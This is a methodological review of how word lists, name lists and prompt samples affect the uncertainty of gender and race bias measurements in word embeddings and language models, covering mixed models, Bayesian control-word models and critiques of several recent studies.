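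GloVe-V works only for GloVe embeddings, and only for words that have more distinct neighbours than the embedding has dimensions. In a collection of New York Times articles, 36% of the words had enough neighbours at 300 dimensions and 96% at 50. Using fewer dimensions covers more rare words but also raises direct bias scores, so the researcher has to use the same number of dimensions throughout.

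Uncertainty in the vectors matters most when two corpora share a word list, because sharing the list removes much of the variation between words from the comparison. In the earlier example with eight words, the differences between the corpora ranged only from 0.01 to 0.02. Suppose sparse data gave every word's score an independent standard error of 0.02 in each corpus. The standard error of the mean difference would then be at least 0.010, rather than 0.002, and a difference of 0.015 would no longer be clearly distinguishable from zero.

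A joint bootstrap would pick up most of that noise, since noisy vectors make the differences vary more from word to word. Adding the GloVe-V margin on top would count some of it twice. But redrawing the test words can't reveal an error in the vector for "she" or "he", because that error shifts every test word's score. GloVe-V therefore adds information when a measure relies on one or two base pairs, especially rare ones.

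## Modelling each word's own effect

The bootstrap gives a margin of error for a whole list. To find out where the variation comes from, a researcher can fit a statistical model in which each word has its own effect. This is especially useful when each word has many scores, for example from different sentences, because the model can separate variation between words from variation among the scores for the same word.

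### Fixed and random effects

Suppose a researcher calculates the cosine between every group word and every occupation on a list. The cosine between "mother" and "nurse" depends on several things at once. Occupations may lie closer to female words than to male ones on average. "Mother" may lie unusually close to all occupations, and "nurse" may lie close to all words for people. "Nurse" may also lean female more strongly than other occupations do. A model can add these up:

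score = μ + (β + dⱼ) × xᵢ + aᵢ + bⱼ + noise

Here i indexes the group words and j the test words. The overall average is μ. Because xᵢ is +½ for a female word and −½ for a male one, β is the average difference between the groups. The group word's own effect is aᵢ. For the test word, bⱼ raises or lowers its scores with both groups, and dⱼ is how much further it leans female than the average test word.

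For example, let μ be 0.20 and β be 0.04. Suppose "mother" has an a of 0.03, "nurse" has a b of 0.05 and a d of 0.10, and the noise is −0.01. The score is then 0.20 + (0.04 + 0.10) × ½ + 0.03 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.34.

β is a fixed effect, because female and male are the only groups in the comparison. The words' own effects are random effects, because the words stand for a larger population. The model usually assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution around zero. It estimates how widely those effects spread, and from that it works out how much β might change with other words. A model that contains both kinds of effect is called a mixed model.

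The random effects don't all matter equally for β. If the researcher scores every occupation against both female and male words, b cancels out because it raises both sides by the same amount. But "mother" appears only on the female side, so its own effect a goes straight into the difference between the groups. With p words for each group and q test words, the variance of the estimate of β is:

2 × variance of a / p + variance of d / q + a noise term

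### The limit on what more sentences can do

Only the noise term shrinks when a researcher collects more scores for the same words. The simplest case is the average score of n words, each tested in m sentences. If v is the variance between words and s² is the variance between sentences that contain the same word, then:

variance of the mean = v/n + s²/(n × m)

However large m becomes, the variance never falls below v/n. The table shows the standard error when the standard deviation is 0.06 between words and 0.20 between sentences:

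| Words | Sentences per word | Total sentences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 0.021 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.010 |

A researcher who treated the 80,000 sentences as separate observations would report a standard error of about 0.0007, nearly thirty times too small. Spreading 800 sentences over eighty words gives a much better estimate than writing 80,000 sentences about eight words.

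A model also has to estimate v from the words. With eight words, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between words runs from about two thirds of the estimate to twice it. With two or three words, the data contain almost no information about v, and adding a random effect can't make up for that.

Psychologists face the same limit when they test many people on a few stimuli, such as words or photographs. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that with a fixed number of stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect can level off well below 100%, even with thousands of participants. If the true difference between two conditions is half a standard deviation and the stimuli account for 30% of the variance in responses, that chance never gets above about 20% with four stimuli per condition. With sixteen per condition, the maximum is about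 70%. They cite one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

Judd and colleagues also suggest a way to add stimuli without collecting more responses. If 30 participants each judge the same 15 stimuli, the study covers 15 stimuli, but if each participant gets a different 15, it covers 450. Someone testing a language model could likewise put different occupations into each sentence template instead of repeating the same 15.

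### Evidence from psychology

Language researchers had worried about their stimuli since Coleman and Clark, but social psychologists mostly ignored the problem. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny partly blame the standard methods, which made it hard to treat both people and stimuli as random. They show that mixed models can do this, and that ignoring either source of variation can seriously bias the results.

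Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016), in *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, measured the size of the problem using responses from visitors to the Project Implicit website, with an average of 3,206 people per test. They studied three tasks, including the Implicit Association Test that WEAT is based on, each covering race, politics and self-esteem. For each of the nine combinations of task and topic, they compared the usual test statistic, which ignores variation between stimuli, with the one from a mixed model. A test statistic is roughly the effect divided by its standard error, so an inflated one makes a result look more certain than it is.

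| Task | What participants do | Usual statistic as a share of the mixed-model one |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Association Test | Sort words and faces with two keys | 171% |
| Affect misattribution procedure | Judge a Chinese character just after seeing a face or word | 245% |
| Evaluative priming task | Sort good and bad words just after seeing a face or word | 308% |

Wolsiefer and colleagues summarise the inflation as about 60%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 109%. That figure is the slope of a line through the nine pairs of statistics, and it depends heavily on the Implicit Association Test, whose statistics were by far the largest. The three shares in the table average about 240%, so the usual statistic was typically more than double the mixed-model one. However, the only conclusion that changed was that the evaluative priming task no longer showed a significant preference by race.

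The inflation was large even though the stimuli differed very little. In the self-esteem version of the Implicit Association Test, differences between people in the size of the effect accounted for 1.28% of the variance in responses, and differences between stimuli for 0.04%. But the test had 3,080 participants and no more than 28 stimuli. Dividing each percentage by the number of people or stimuli gives about 0.0004 for people and at least 0.0014 for stimuli, so the stimuli contributed at least three times as much to the uncertainty.

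With 50 participants, the figure for people would be 0.026 and the stimuli would hardly matter, so the inflation is probably smaller in a psychology study of ordinary size. Measures of bias in text are often closer to the large studies, because an embedding may learn from millions of sentences, leaving little other noise to mask the differences between eight words.

Ignoring variation between stimuli can also produce many false positives. *Power and Type-1 Error Trade-Off in ANOVA versus Linear Mixed-Effects Models* describes simulations based on data from 1,590 people who took the approach-avoidance task, another implicit measure. In these simulations, the traditional analysis had a false-positive rate of up to 58%, and the rate was still above the intended 5% when the variation between stimuli was an eighth as large. Properly specified mixed models stayed close to 5%.

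None of this makes the stimuli representative. Wolsiefer and colleagues say that a mixed model supports conclusions about other stimuli chosen in similarly convenient ways. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, complains that methods papers have asked for large numbers of stimuli but paid little attention to how to choose them. In the Project Implicit data, for example, the faces in the race tests belonged to professional basketball players, and Wolsiefer and colleagues wonder whether this influenced the results. If it did, a random effect for each face couldn't correct for it, because all the faces have it in common.

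### A Bayesian model with control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak built a model of this kind for word embeddings, as an alternative to WEAT and similar scores. They measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a lower number means that two words are closer. Each group word has distances to four kinds of attribute word:

| Kind of attribute | Meaning | Example for "aunt" |
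|---|---|---|
| Associated | A stereotype about the word's own group | nurse |
| Different | A stereotype about another group | janitor |
| Human | A word to do with human activity | breakfast |
| Neutral | A word with no obvious connection | clock |

If the embedding is biased, the associated words should be systematically closer than the rest. The human and neutral words are controls that show what distances to expect without a stereotype. Manzini and colleagues earlier treated an average distance of 0.859 between religious words and stereotypes as a sign of bias, because unrelated words should have a distance of 1. But in the same Reddit embedding, about 44% of the distances between religious words and neutral words were at least as far from 1 as 0.859 is.

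The model has two levels:

distance ~ Normal(average for this group word and kind of attribute, σ)

average for this group word ~ Normal(overall average for this kind of attribute, τ)

"Aunt" thus gets four averages of its own, but the model pulls each one towards the overall average for its kind. The weight that a word's own data receive is approximately:

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of attribute words. Suppose a group word has an average distance of 0.80 to four associated words, while the overall average is 0.96. If τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.10, the weight is 0.5 and the model's estimate is 0.88. With sixteen associated words, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 0.83. The model moves further from the overall average when it has more evidence about the individual word.

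A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report 89% intervals, the narrowest ranges that contain 89% of the posterior probability. They applied the model to word lists for gender, race and religion and to two sets of WEAT words, using Google News, GloVe and Reddit embeddings where the words were available.

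The intervals were wide because the lists were short, and the results usually gave no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. For religion, words were not systematically closer to stereotypes about their own group than to stereotypes about other groups in any of the three embeddings. Flowers and insects differed in the expected direction, but only very slightly.

Gender was the only topic with noticeable differences for individual group words, but its overall averages for associated and different words were about the same. In the Reddit embedding, gender words had a distance of about 0.6 to both kinds of stereotype and about 0.9 to both control lists. Gender words were therefore close to both stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations, perhaps because all these words describe people. The human control list can't rule out that explanation, because it consists mostly of words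 such as "walk" and "breakfast".

These results are not good evidence that the embeddings are unbiased. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judged differences by whether the intervals overlapped, which they admit is crude. Intervals can overlap even when a small difference appears for nearly every group word. The same can happen when two corpora are compared using a shared word list. Calculating the posterior for the difference between associated and different words directly would be better.

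The intervals are probably still too narrow, because the model has an effect for each group word but none for each attribute word. If "greedy" has an unusual vector, its distances to all fifteen religious words may shift together, but the model treats them as fifteen separate pieces of evidence. Adding an effect for each attribute word would account for this and probably widen the intervals further.

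### Choosing priors and control lists

The prior for each overall average is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 95% of the probability lies between 0.41 and 1.59. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call their priors slightly sceptical because they are centred on words being unrelated. But this prior allows the averages for two kinds of attribute to differ by about 0.4, more than any difference described above, so it is unlikely to have hidden a bias.

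The prior for the spread between group words matters more when the list is short. It is an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5, which is much larger than the typical spread of cosines in an embedding. The data can largely override this prior with fourteen gender words, but with only two or three, the prior would strongly affect the width of the intervals. A researcher with a short list should refit the model with a smaller prior mean, such as 0.1, and report both results.

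Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak chose the control words by intuition, so the doubts about hand-picked lists apply to these words too. The neutral list includes "eid", "epistles" and "parable", which are poor controls for "quran" and "bible", as well as the first names "billy" and "donovan". The human list includes "storage" and "policies". The neutral list is long enough that a few odd words probably make little difference, but a researcher could easily avoid them by drawing 200 words at random from the embedding's own word list, matched to the stereotype words in frequency. Ordinary vocabulary is one of the few populations with such a ready-made sampling frame. The sample would represent typical words rather than words somebody judged to be free of bias.

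### A mixed model for language models

In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan use a mixed model to test masked language models, which predict hidden words in a sentence. They hide the gendered word in a sentence such as "My father is cautious" and record the probability that the language model gives "father". They then hide "cautious" too and record the probability again. The association score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If "cautious" raises the probability of "father" from 1% to 2%, the score is log 2, or 0.69.

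Their model for these scores is:

score = μ + β × gender + template effect + trait-word effect + noise

Each template and trait word has its own random effect. Sentences that the language model scores as more natural get more weight. The bias score is β, and a positive value means the traits are more strongly associated with men.

Shrestha and colleagues first applied the method to two earlier studies. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt had tested occupations that employ mostly women, mostly men or similar numbers of both, and Limisiewicz and Mareček had tested nouns that should be neutral.

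| Test words | Original bias score | Mixed-model bias score | R² for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 balanced occupations | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 20 mostly female occupations | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| 20 mostly male occupations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 104 neutral nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Shrestha and colleagues measure effect size with R², the share of the variation in scores that gender accounts for. They call values from 0.01 to 0.09 small, and treat a bias score with an R² below 0.01 as no bias, even if it is statistically significant. By this standard, the neutral nouns show a small bias.

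The paper describes the scores as a close match, although the score for mostly female occupations shrank by 30%. A close match is weak evidence about whether the random effects were needed, because they mainly change the margin of error rather than the average. The new conclusion about the neutral nouns comes from R².

Effect sizes were also useful in their main study, which tested seven language models on words for personality and character. For the four smaller models, 29 of the 36 bias scores were statistically significant, but none had more than a small effect size. With well over a thousand sentences per template, even a slight difference can be significant.

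### Which words still have no effect

The model in this study includes a random effect for each template and trait word. Each template and trait word appears with both male and female words, so its own effect largely cancels out when genders are compared, like b in the first model above. The model omits the random effects that matter most for this comparison, which would let the gender gap differ from one trait or template to another, as d does.

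Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue that researchers should include every random effect their design allows. In a 2011 draft, Barr and colleagues warned that leaving out differences of the d kind can lead to "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that the fullest model can make real effects harder to detect, and prefer to include only the random effects that the data support. When their fullest model wouldn't run, Wolsiefer and colleagues kept the random effects that contribute substantially to the standard error of the comparison they cared about. For the Implicit Association Test, adding several others changed the test statistics by less than 1%.

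By that rule, the gender gap should be allowed to vary between templates. For words about empathy, the language model BERT-large had a bias score of 2.49 with the two templates without the word "personality" and 0.07 with the four that include it. If each template had the score for its type, the six would average 0.88, with a standard error of about 0.5 and a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.2. Shrestha and colleagues report an overall score of 0.99 and count it as a small bias, but six templates are too few to tell whether it would appear with new ones. Reporting the two types separately would be more informative.

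The 94 pairs of gendered words, such as actress–actor and duchess–duke, have no random effect. Each word belongs to only one gender, so its own effect doesn't cancel out. If "duchess" fits badly into a sentence about being cautious, this can only enter the model as noise or as part of the difference between women and men. Each new sentence about a duchess also counts as new evidence about women.

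If the gendered words' own effects had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the bias score with 94 independent words for each gender would be at least √(2/94), or about 0.15, no matter how many sentences the researchers used. Some of the significant scores for the smaller models were as low as 0.07. With seven words for each gender, the minimum standard error would be 0.53. The true minimum for the longer list is somewhat higher than 0.15, because words such as "lady" and "nun" appear in it more than once.

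Shrestha and colleagues' comparison of the 94 pairs with seven common ones suggests that these effects are not negligible. They call the method only slightly sensitive to the gendered words because the effect sizes stayed small. That is fair for R², but BERT-large's average bias score across the nine traits fell from 0.70 to 0.28 with the shorter list.

The study therefore leaves untested whether its results would hold for other words for women and men. Its code and data are public, so another researcher could check by fitting a fuller model:

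score ~ gender + (1 + gender | template) + (1 + gender | trait word) + (1 | gendered word)

In this notation, "1" gives each item its own average score, and "1 + gender" also gives it its own gender gap. Six templates may be too few to estimate how much the gap varies between them, but there are plenty of gendered words to estimate the last term.

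## Word lists in tests of language models

Researchers can test a language model that writes text without comparing vectors, by studying what it writes or how likely it is to write particular words next. They still depend on word lists to supply the names or occupations for a prompt, and to define which next words count as male or female and which words in the finished text count as gendered.

### Filling gaps in prompts

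Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, took the 500 most popular American first names for each gender from the 1980s and from the 2010s. They drew pairs of names at random and asked five small models which name best filled the gap in sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025." With 30 sentences and 2,000 pairs per model, they collected 300,000 answers.

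Few lists in bias research have such a clear sampling frame. The names are random draws from official birth records, so the results apply to popular names in general, not only to a few that someone picked. However, each name was equally likely to be drawn, so the 500th most popular counts as much as the first, and the sample represents popular names rather than the people who have them.

The sentences also affect the results, and they were not chosen at random. Four of the five models favoured names from the 1980s, which Bhetwal and colleagues call a bias towards older names. But four of the five example sentences they give describe adults, who celebrate a 45th birthday, save for retirement, file taxes or attend a 20th school reunion. A person who turned 45 in 2025 was born around 1980, so the older name is a sensible answer. With more sentences about children, this preference might well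 have shrunk or reversed. All five models also favoured female names, which is harder to explain this way because the sentences were meant to be gender-neutral.

The order of the two names affected the choice more than anything about the names themselves. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Random ordering stops this from favouring one group, but a study that always listed the male name first would have found a large bias towards men.

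### Adding up next-word probabilities

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) used one word list to fill in the prompts and two more to score the models' predictions. They gave models short prompts such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities of 11 male next words, including "he", "his", "male" and "boy". They did the same for 11 female words, then divided each total by the two totals combined.

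Suppose the male words have a total probability of 0.0003 and the female words 0.0001. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which looks like a strong male lean. Yet the model would continue with one of the 22 words only four times in 10,000, so the score describes a very unusual set of continuations. Few people would write "accountant is his", and the lists can't capture "accountant is a man", because the next word there is "a". The lists also include "himselves" and "herselves", which hardly anyone writes.

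Lum and colleagues checked whether short tests like this one predict bias in longer texts. They had seven models write bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises about the same 40 occupations, and found no correspondence between bias in the short tests and bias in these texts. Among three sizes of Llama 2, for example, the middle one was the least biased in all three short tests, but in only two of nine comparisons of longer texts. A size picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. Three sizes of one old model are weak evidence, but the study is a good reason not to assume that a model with a low bias score on a short test will also show little bias in stories.

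Next-word tests also exclude some words because of how language models split text. Models predict tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. If a model splits "chairwoman" into "chair" and "woman", the probability of "chair" also covers "chairman" and "chairperson". To get the probability of "chairwoman", the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of its pieces. If "chair" has a probability of 0.02 and "woman" follows it 10% of the time, "chairwoman" has a probability of 0.002. A test that measures the probability of only one token has to drop such words, which will mostly be rarer ones, probably including new pronouns such as "xemself".

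Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, avoided this by adding every gendered word on their list to BERT's vocabulary as a single token. But the probability a model gives a new token means little until further training, because the model has not yet been trained on that token.

Thakur and colleagues then measured how much more confidently BERT predicted one word of a gendered pair than the other. He–she had the largest average difference, at 0.317, and the names Will–May came next, at 0.316. However, they used a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, so it can't tell these names from the verbs "will" and "may". The Will–May difference probably reflects how the verbs are used rather than gender bias.

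In principle, ambiguous words should be less of a problem in language models than in static embeddings, because the surrounding text can show which meaning is intended. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) uses this to study race, testing the words "black" and "white" on their own and again after the instruction "Consider black and white purely as colors." Static embeddings don't allow that distinction. But the advantage disappears when a prompt presents words as a bare list, or when a program counts words without considering the sentences around them.

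### Counting gendered words in the output

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, depend on such a count. They looked for neurons, small units inside a model, that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or gender-neutral language. They then asked the model to rewrite sentences in one of these forms while they switched off the neurons for the other two. To see whether this worked, they calculated the share of words in the output that belong to each category:

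share for a category = number of words from its list / total number of words

You and colleagues report using 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms. The lists they print are longer, with about 170 masculine and 120 neutral terms, so it is unclear which words the program counted. To justify the lists, they write only that they curated the terms. They give no source for the lists and no rule for including a word. Two annotators checked samples of the sentences and of the output, but not the lists.

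You and colleagues point out that "actor" can be masculine or neutral, and they put a pronoun in every test sentence to make the gender clear. But their masculine list includes "actor", so "the actor said they were tired" would count as having one masculine word even though it is a correct rewrite. "Host", "usher" and "patron" are also on the masculine list. The neutral list includes "manager", "student" and "people", so "she is a manager" counts as having one feminine word and one neutral word. The lists include "father" and "mother" but not their plurals. The neutral list omits "themself", although the prompt for creating test sentences allows it.

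A few such words matter more because the effects are small. In one experiment, keeping only the feminine neurons active raised the share of feminine words by 0.17 percentage points, or 17 words in 10,000. In the matching experiment for masculine neurons, the rise was two words in 10,000. The model could produce that rise just by using "actor" slightly more often.

The human evaluation is better evidence that the method works, because it doesn't depend on the lists. The two annotators judged that 99% and 94% of the rewritten sentences had the intended gender, compared with 85% and 87% without the intervention. A researcher who has to rely on counting could rerun the count in seconds without the ambiguous words and report which words account for most of the change.

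### Implicit Association Tests for chat models

Chat models can't take the Implicit Association Test in its original form, because it relies on people's reaction times. Bai and colleagues adapted it as the LLM Word Association Test, which asks a model to sort words instead. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model sees a shuffled list of career and family words and has to write "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. The score is:

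score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If a model assigns seven of eight career words to Ben and six of eight family words to Julia, its score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A model that assigns every word to Ben scores 0, because the test measures how the names are paired with the two categories, not an overall preference for one name.

That study reused words only from tests in which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. This suits its purpose, since reasoning can't reduce a bias that isn't there. But the average score across the selected tests would exaggerate the models' overall bias.

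Reusing words from a human test does not make a test of language models equivalent to the original. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) took 32 words from validated human tests and had 24 models sort them as self-interest or other-interest. The paper concedes that the result is closer to a "semantic association task" than to a measure of implicit attitudes.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and language models. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that borrows words from languages such as Sranan, Papiamento and English, and people associate it with migrant communities. The researchers gave human participants an ordinary Implicit Association Test with six Straattaal words. For seven language models, they used the word-sorting test with 75 Straattaal words, their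 standard Dutch equivalents, and two names, one of which suggested a migration background.

All seven models linked Straattaal with the migrant names, with scores from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer list helps check that the pattern doesn't depend on a handful of words, but it isn't a random selection. Oldenhof and colleagues asked models to explain candidate words and kept the 75 that the models explained correctly most often. They also chose models that had enough knowledge of Straattaal and associated the names with the intended groups. The results therefore apply to well-known words and to models with a fair knowledge of Straattaal.

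Counting only the Straattaal words that each model had explained correctly lowered the scores by 0.08 on average. One might expect the opposite, with stronger associations for words a model can explain. Perhaps the models matched the unfamiliar words with a foreign-looking name because the words looked foreign too. If so, part of the score reflects spelling rather than attitudes to Straattaal.

Forty people then took the word-sorting test with the original six words. They averaged 0.84, and in 100 of 160 rounds they sorted every word according to the stereotype. They had probably noticed that the list contained two kinds of Dutch and applied a rule. Because this is deliberate reasoning, Oldenhof and colleagues call the test indirect rather than implicit. With such a rule, the choice of words would hardly affect people's scores, as long as they could tell the two kinds apart. The models' answers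 varied more between words, so the list matters more for them.

Researchers can also check a word list with synonyms. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), a study of chatbots that play romantic partners, added a synonym for each association word. This can show whether a result depends on one particular word, but the synonyms are close in meaning to the original words. If a list of words for submissiveness covers only quiet obedience, its synonyms probably will too.

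### First names as group words

First names are convenient group words in tests of chat models, since a researcher can change the name on a job application and leave everything else the same. But as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) puts it, "A name rarely points to one clean attribute." The name can also suggest class, age, religion or region.

Some of these differences can come from how researchers choose the names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make decisions, uses 30 names, five for each combination of race and gender. Its white and Black first names come from studies that send employers fictitious job applications, for which researchers want names that clearly signal race. No standard list existed for Hispanic names, so the benchmark uses some of the most common ones in US records. A difference between Black and Hispanic applicants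 could therefore partly reflect a difference between distinctive names and common ones. The benchmark recalculates its results with each name left out in turn, which would show whether a single name skews them, but not whether a selection rule affects a whole group.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared three name lists. From each of three published sources, they took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race (Black or white) and gender. The lists share few names, and choosing the most strongly associated ones produced some odd results:

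| Source | Examples from the white lists | Examples from the Black lists |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenman and colleagues | Avrohom, Yitzchok, Aoife, Hadleigh | Antwaun, Antwoine, Antwone, Jamyah |
| Elder and Hayes | Adam, Bill, Karen, Nancy | Abdul, Mohammad, Jamal, Latoya |
| Tzioumis | Stavros, Shlomo, Bjorn, Liesl | Hattie, Mamie, Roosevelt, Tyrone |

"Yitzchok" and "Stavros" are hardly typical names for white Americans, though they may be excellent evidence that someone is white. "Hattie" and "Mamie" suggest an older generation than "Jamyah" does, and "Mohammad" suggests a religion. With spelling variants such as "Antwaun" and "Antwone", a list of 50 names contains less independent information than its length suggests.

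Tonneau and colleagues put each name in a note before a question about health, salary or the law, and measured how the answers changed compared with no name. The changes had a correlation of about 0.99 between different lists of names for the same race, but also between Black and white names. The agreement between lists therefore seems to come mostly from the effect of adding any name at all, which makes it weak evidence that the choice of list doesn't matter.

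The lists differed much more in how clearly they signalled race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of the prompts with typically Black names, depending on the list. If a model reacts only to the race it infers, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as about 0.036 with the clearest list and 0.009 with the least clear. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model's guesses when asked may not match how it uses a name otherwise. Even so, researchers should test whether a model infers race from the names before they treat a small difference as evidence of fairness.

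Replacing names with another signal of race changed the conclusions far more than switching name lists. Besides names, Tonneau and colleagues tried African American English, earlier conversations with Black and white users, and plain statements of race. For eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race got better outcomes. A test using only names could therefore support a conclusion about names, but not about race in general.

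An earlier study found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used the same 40 name pairs, five for each combination of race and gender, in job and loan applications and in descriptions of emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

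Both studies used the same names, so the names alone can't explain why the reversal didn't appear. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason, though the studies also differed in other ways, such as whether models could rank applicants equally. The result doesn't rule out small biases. Black job applicants, for instance, scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on the five-point rating scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the models recognised the names, and that names also signal class.

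### Words and sentences written by models

Researchers increasingly use language models to write test material. In the studies here, the models mostly wrote sentences around words from other sources, which makes the sentences more varied but does not fill the gaps in the word list.

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, started from an unusually well-defined list. They used the Pile, a large collection of training text, to measure how strongly each word is associated with "she" and "he":

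δ(w) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. The researchers kept words with a δ between −0.263 and 0.263. With natural logarithms, a word in this range has an association with one pronoun at most 1.3 times as strong as with the other. About 21,700 words qualified, from "time" and "good" to "disarrange", and the researchers drew 500 of them at random.

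Defining neutral words by usage suits this study, because Belem and colleagues were looking for bias that gendered words in the sentence couldn't explain. ChatGPT wrote short sentences containing each word and a pronoun, and the researchers compared the probabilities that 28 models, all now old, gave each sentence with "he" and with "she". The models gave the two versions roughly equal probabilities for only 9% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model and the set of sentences.

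The 500 words were drawn at random, but the sentences reflect what ChatGPT tends to write. The researchers asked for sentences with each pronoun separately so that one gender's typical situations wouldn't dominate. They also had ChatGPT remove any pair in which it classed either version as unnatural. That step could hide bias, because a sentence that ChatGPT classes as natural only with "he" may be the kind for which other models also favour "he".

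You and colleagues had GPT-4o write 8,600 sentences for each of their three categories. They supplied the gendered terms from a public collection of inclusive language, so the model added situations but no new terms. In the examples in their prompt, an ad-woman checks her presentation before sending it to her manager and an ad-man revises his campaign proposal. Two examples are too few to establish a stereotype, but a model may imitate them thousands of times, much as crowd workers may have repeated the examples in the 2016 questionnaire. Annotators checked 200 sentences for grammar and correct gender but not for stereotyped behavior, so it remains unclear whether the sentences repeat familiar stereotypes.

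Language models seem more useful for these tasks when people can check all their output. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate 546 pieces of text into African American English, and a native speaker who reviewed all of them corrected only two. Those pieces combine into 14,440 prompts, so the review covered the wording of the whole test.

### Test questions as a sample

Bias tests for language models need a sample of prompts as well as a sample of words. If every word appears in every prompt, the uncertainty in an average score is:

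variance of the mean = variance between words / n + variance between prompts / p + noise / (n × p)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 between words and 0.10 between prompts, and noise is negligible. With 75 words and six prompts, the standard error is 0.047. Doubling the number of words reduces it to 0.044, while doubling the number of prompts reduces it to 0.037. The six prompts therefore cause most of the uncertainty, even though researchers may focus only on the word list.

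Some changes to a prompt affect results more than others. Oldenhof and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.36 when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the difference between Black and white applicants changed by at most 0.02 points, perhaps because the new wording affected both groups alike.

Some researchers leave this uncertainty out. Lum and colleagues report no margin of error for their next-word scores because they treat the prompts as fixed. That is correct if the conclusion covers only those 40 occupations, but they use the scores to decide which model is less biased in general.

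They do give a margin of error for the longer texts, but it accounts only for variation among stories about the same occupation. With 30 stories per occupation, split about evenly between women and men, the standard error of the average male lean is about 0.03. If the lean also varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 0.4, the choice of 40 occupations would add a standard error of 0.06. Half of the occupations employ mostly women and half mostly men, so even this larger figure wouldn't apply to occupations with a balanced workforce.

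Large numbers of prompts can hide the same problem. Oldenhof and colleagues report a t-statistic of 91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implies that they counted more than 1,200 answers as separate observations. All of these answers come from the same 75 pairs of words and six ways of phrasing the task. The average of 0.87 is high enough that the conclusion is safe, but Qwen3-30B's score of 0.05 is also "significant" by this calculation, and that result might not hold with a new set of words. The 14.8 million prompts in the study by Tonneau and colleagues likewise come from combining much smaller lists. Their 4,440 health questions, for example, combine 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care.

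Vohra and Ravikiran come closer to treating their questions as a sample. Their statistical model has a random effect for each name pair and each application, and they repeat the analysis leaving out each one in turn. But they have only 12 applications in each field, which they concede is a small number for a general conclusion about hiring or lending.

They also describe a mistake that is easy to make when using only some of the questions. In a smaller test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but the Black and white names in that subset belonged to different applications, and the applications with Black names were weaker. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording was only −0.01. Drawing whole applications, each with its full set of names, would have prevented the mistake, for the same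 reason that a bootstrap has to keep base pairs together.

A larger sample of questions can't correct for a narrow choice of topics. Lum and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Weidinger and colleagues in which 17% of bias benchmarks dealt specifically with gender and occupation. Drawing questions at random from existing benchmarks would give a precise picture of the topics researchers like to test, which may differ considerably from the situations in which people use these models.
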